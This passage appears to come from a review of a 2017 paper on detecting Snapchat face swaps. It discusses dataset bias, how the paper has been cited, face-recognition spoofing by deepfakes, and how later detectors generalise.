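Similar problems have turned up in much larger datasets. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) ranked videos by file size per second, ignoring the picture and sound. This gave an AUC of over 0.91 on one widely used deepfake dataset and about 0.86 on another. On a third, it was no better than guessing, so the problem depends on how researchers build the dataset.

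WLMP cannot use the file size, and Astrid and Foteinopoulou do not establish whether the same differences show up in the pixels. In other cases, such differences do show up there. According to *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026), Grommelt and colleagues found in 2025 that detectors trained on a popular set of AI-generated images had learned differences in JPEG compression and image size between the genuine and generated images.

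Snapchat probably didn't leave an obvious mark on every frame. Some of the detectors should have found such a mark, but even the best had a frame EER of 16.9% on Snapchat. But a faint mark could explain much of the 2017 method's modest lead over guessing.

A partial remedy is to pair each fake in the training set with the genuine video it was made from, as in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025). For the Snapchat set, each swap would be paired with the host's original video, so the person, room and lighting would be the same in both. Only the swap would have the app's processing, unless the original also went through Snapchat.

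Another problem is that the folds keep the hosts apart but apparently not the donors. Each donor appears in about seven swapped videos, and a fold covers only three or four hosts, so if no host-donor pair repeats, a typical donor must appear in at least two folds and usually more. None of the donors appears in the genuine videos, so a detector could learn to associate certain donors' skin texture or photograph quality with swapping, and then be tested on videos with the same donors.

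A later paper, *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), gives some idea of how much this kind of overlap can matter. It removed training fakes that involved the same two people as fakes in the test set. A detector built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, then had an AUC of 0.759, compared with 0.819 when the same number of fakes were removed at random. In the Snapchat set, only the donor recurs, not the pair, so the effect could be smaller. Agarwal and colleagues could measure it with their existing videos by keeping each test video's donor, as well as its host, out of the training folds.

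## How has deepfake research used and cited the paper?

Later researchers mostly cite *SWAPPED!* as early work on face swaps. They have borrowed its view of an altered video as a kind of presentation attack and grouped its detector with others that look for traces of blending. The dataset and the WLMP feature seem to have had less influence outside the authors' group. Agarwal and colleagues had not released the dataset more than a year after the conference, and by then many researchers were turning to neural networks.

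### Was it the first?

The conference took place in early October 2017, just before the word "deepfake" appeared. In their survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, Mirsky and Lee (2020) trace the word to a Reddit user of that name who, at the end of 2017, was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. They count three articles on the subject in 2017 and over 250 from 2018 to 2020.

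The paper was early, but it was not the first on detecting swapped faces. In July 2017, Zhou, Han and colleagues had presented a detector and a dataset in *Two-Stream Neural Networks for Tampered Face Detection*, at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR. They too used consumer software, making 1,005 swapped images with an iPhone app, SwapMe, and 1,005 with an open-source program, FaceSwap. Their paper mentions an older dataset that had only 25 images with tampered faces.

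Zhou and colleagues' detector combined two neural networks. The first, GoogLeNet, checked the face for signs of tampering. The second checked small patches for differences in noise and other traces left by the camera. MagNet later took its filters from GoogLeNet.

*Automated face swapping and its detection*, by Zhang and colleagues, dates from about the same time. Its detector, like the WLMP detector, fed a hand-designed description of the image to a conventional classifier. According to *Swapped Face Detection using Deep Learning and Subjective Assessment* (Ding, Raziei and colleagues, 2019), the detector was over 92% accurate on 10,000 images, half of them swapped, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on swaps they had made with their own technique.

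It is more plausible that Agarwal and colleagues collected the first video dataset of swaps made with a phone app, since both of these earlier datasets contain still images. The 2017 abstract describes the database as "novel" but not as the first of its kind.

### Deepfakes as presentation attacks

Pavel Korshunov and Sébastien Marcel of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland make the most substantial use of the paper in *DeepFakes*, posted in December 2018. They cite Agarwal and colleagues for the idea of a digital presentation attack and apply it to deepfakes. If a deepfake is a presentation attack, detectors designed for printed photographs and replayed videos are an obvious thing to try.

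Korshunov and Marcel made 320 deepfake videos at each of two quality levels. (They give the total as 620, but it should be 640.) Their best detector came from research on presentation attacks. It computed 129 measures of image quality, such as blurriness and the amount of noise, and passed them to an SVM. The alternatives did much worse on the low-quality fakes:

| Detector | EER, low-quality deepfakes (%) |
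|---|---:|
| Mismatch between lips and speech | 41.8 |
| Raw pixels with a simple classifier | 39.48 |
| Image quality with a simple classifier | 20.52 |
| Image quality with an SVM | 3.33 |

This is fairly good support for borrowing from the older field. Some of the 129 measures also capture the kind of evidence WLMP relies on, because blurring makes a face smoother. But the best detector's error rate nearly tripled, to 8.97%, on the high-quality fakes. Korshunov and Marcel changed both the blending method and the resolution between the two versions, so resolution may not explain the whole increase.

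Korshunov and Marcel did not test WLMP. They also could not test their own detectors on the Snapchat videos, because Agarwal and colleagues had not released them as promised. They thought the collection could interest other researchers because so many people use Snapchat, although they considered its swaps "not really Deepfakes".

### Would a swap pass as the donor?

Korshunov and Marcel also ran the kind of verification test that the 2017 paper lacked. They enrolled each person from two genuine videos and used that person's other eight videos to set the threshold for two face recognition networks, VGG and FaceNet. With genuine videos, the equal error rates were 0.03% for VGG and 0.00% for FaceNet, so at these thresholds they almost never confused one person with another.

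VGG still accepted 274 of the 320 high-quality deepfakes (85.62%), and FaceNet accepted 304 (95.00%). FaceNet accepted more even though it was more accurate on genuine faces. One likely reason is that a system good at recognising a person from the face alone will also recognise that face on someone else's head.

These figures may be somewhat high for swaps in general. Korshunov and Marcel chose pairs of people who already looked alike, with similar moustaches or hairstyles, so the parts of the head the software did not change would also have resembled the donor.

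In *Face Deepfakes*, a review of the field, Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues (2025) tested newer face-swapping software against five face recognition models. At the strictest of their three thresholds, swaps made with the program SimSwap succeeded 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and those made with FSGAN succeeded 8% to 95% of the time.

The variation between recognition systems is more informative than either program's best result. FSGAN's swaps nearly always fooled one model and rarely fooled another, so we can't infer much about other systems from a high success rate against one. This also applies to the results for Snapchat swaps with FaceVACS. We now know that face swaps can pass verification, but we still can't tell how often Snapchat's would have.

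### Does WLMP look for blending?

Mirsky and Lee's survey lists the 2017 detector among methods that look for artefacts where software has blended a new face into the frame. Other methods in the group use edge detectors, measures of image quality or frequency analysis. According to the survey, methods that search for the boundary fail if an attacker passes the fake through another network that repaints the join, or uses a network that generates the whole frame and so leaves no join.

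This criticism only partly fits WLMP, which doesn't search for a boundary. A face without one might still be suspiciously smooth, and the detector could then catch it. MagNet was also highly accurate on GAN-edited images when it had trained on the same GAN, which suggests that this family of features can pick up something other than a boundary.

Mirsky and Lee also point out that noise and networks that sharpen images can interfere with detectors that look for blurred content, a criticism that fits WLMP much better. Very little noise would be needed to interfere with WLMP. Suppose that, for each pixel of a swapped face, an attacker adds 1 to the brightness, subtracts 1 or leaves it alone, with equal probability. Nobody would see the difference, but by the published formula about 65% of the perfectly flat patches would change from 0 to 255, the value of ordinary textured skin.

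The noise would have to survive any later video compression, and training the SVM on noisy swaps might recover some of the lost accuracy. Still, an attacker who knew the formula could easily make a swap look less smooth. Agarwal and colleagues tested swaps as the app produced them, so their error rates apply to attackers who aren't trying to evade the detector.

The paper is also a little odd as an inclusion in the survey, because Mirsky and Lee's definition of a deepfake requires a deep neural network, which excludes the Snapchat videos. They presumably include the detector because it looks for a trace that deepfakes can share with older kinds of face swap.

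### Why some surveys leave it out

*DeepFakes and Beyond* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020), a survey with 200 references, does not cite the 2017 paper. Neither does the review by Fernando and colleagues. Both reviews cite other work by Singh and Vatsa's group, so both teams knew of the group's research.

The 2020 survey by Tolosana and colleagues covers swaps made with classical computer graphics as well as deepfakes, and it includes Zhou and colleagues' 2017 detector, so its scope doesn't explain why it omits the paper. A more likely reason, though this is a guess, is that the paper's dataset wasn't released. The survey's tables list only public datasets, and later researchers couldn't compare their results with WLMP's on the same videos. Korshunov and Marcel, by contrast, released their deepfakes along with their code and detection scores, and both reviews cite them.

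The reviews do cite other papers by the group. Tolosana and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on retouched photographs, papers from 2018 and 2020 on detecting both retouching and GAN-made changes, and Majumdar and colleagues' 2019 work on replacing parts of a face. Fernando and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues' 2020 paper on Face2Face. The group had moved from one app's swaps to a much wider range of alterations, and it returned to WLMP with MagNet in 2021.

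### What replaced hand-designed features?

Texture features remained in use after deepfakes arrived. *Dynamic texture analysis for detecting fake faces in video sequences* (2020) still used SVMs, one for each kind of fake. Its features described short stretches of video instead of separate frames, so they could capture how texture changed over time. WLMP can't do this because it processes each frame alone. In that study, the useful traces were mostly in the lower part of the face, a pattern that WLMP's histogram would hide.

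Neural networks gradually took over because they could learn which traces to use and held up better when compression had removed fine detail. They also benefited from much larger datasets. Ding and colleagues, for example, assembled 420,053 images, 263,123 of them swapped, from photographs of 86 celebrities. They mention the 2017 paper in three short sentences and note that it used videos, while they chose still images to avoid large numbers of nearly identical frames, a problem the Snapchat set has.

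Their detector started from ResNet-18, a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its final layers and trained the new ones on swapped and genuine faces, then adjusted the rest of the network. The detector caught over 96% of the swaps with very few false alarms. This result isn't directly comparable with WLMP's results on Snapchat videos, since the fakes, the amount of training data and the protocol all differ.

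Ding and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of images and pick the one that looked more fake. They used the answers to rank 400 images, and the ranking had a correlation of over 0.75 with the detector's scores. They did this because they thought malicious swaps are ultimately meant to fool people. Mirsky and Lee similarly distinguish deepfakes, which are meant to fool people, from attempts to fool a machine. SWAPPED! was instead motivated by the concern that a swap could fool a face recognition system. A swap that fools a person may not fool such a system, and vice versa, because a person may notice an odd join that doesn't affect the system's similarity score, or miss a change in the face that lowers it.

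### Detection on unfamiliar fakes

High accuracy on familiar fakes did not reliably carry over to new ones. Tolosana and colleagues collected results for several detectors on datasets of increasing quality. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50. DeepfakeTIMIT is Korshunov and Marcel's dataset, and the DFDC preview is an early release from a detection competition that Facebook launched in 2019.

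| Detector | UADFV (2018) | DeepfakeTIMIT, high quality (2018) | DFDC preview (2019) | Celeb-DF (2019) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-stream network | 85.1 | 73.5 | 61.4 | 53.8 |
| MesoNet, a small neural network | 84.3 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 54.8 |
| Head pose with an SVM | 89.0 | 53.2 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| Network for traces of face warping | 97.7 | 99.7 | 75.5 | 64.6 |

The head-pose detector was trained on UADFV, which helps explain its good score there. All four detectors did badly on Celeb-DF, whose generated faces have higher resolution and less colour mismatch.

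Zhou and colleagues presented the two-stream network in 2017, and the version in these tests was trained on SwapMe images. Its results are therefore the closest available indication of how a detector trained on phone-app swaps from that period would do on later deepfakes. It was useful on the crude early ones but barely better than guessing on Celeb-DF. WLMP uses different evidence and might have done better or worse, but because it measures smoothness, it would probably become less accurate as generated faces became sharper.

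*When Handcrafted Features and Deep Features Meet Mismatched Training and Test Sets* (2022) compared hand-designed features with learned ones on FaceForensics++, an extension of the FaceForensics dataset with four kinds of manipulation. The best detector was Xception, a neural network that learns its own features. It was over 99% accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of manipulation, but its accuracy fell sharply when the kinds differed.

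That problem remains. Fernando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that detection had lagged behind the software for making deepfakes. Even the CLIP-based detector in *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), which used a much more capable image model than any available in 2017, was far from reliable on unfamiliar pairs of people.

In *De-Fake*, Padhi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that the traces many detectors look for are becoming too faint, while one-click programs such as Roop let people without technical skills make convincing swaps. Their method, SafeVision, compares the suspicious image with a genuine image of the person it appears to show. It takes features from several layers of a pretrained recognition network and uses them to train a classifier on pairs of images, either two genuine images of a person or one genuine image and one swap. A second version looks for anything outside the normal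 range of genuine images.

Padhi and colleagues report that SafeVision works across several datasets and swapping programs. It wouldn't help with a video of a stranger on social media unless a genuine image of that person was available. But it suits the bank login that worried Agarwal and colleagues, because the bank already has the customer's enrolled photograph. WLMP analyses only the new video. A good swap copies much of what makes the donor recognisable, so SafeVision depends on the swap getting some other aspect of the donor's appearance wrong.
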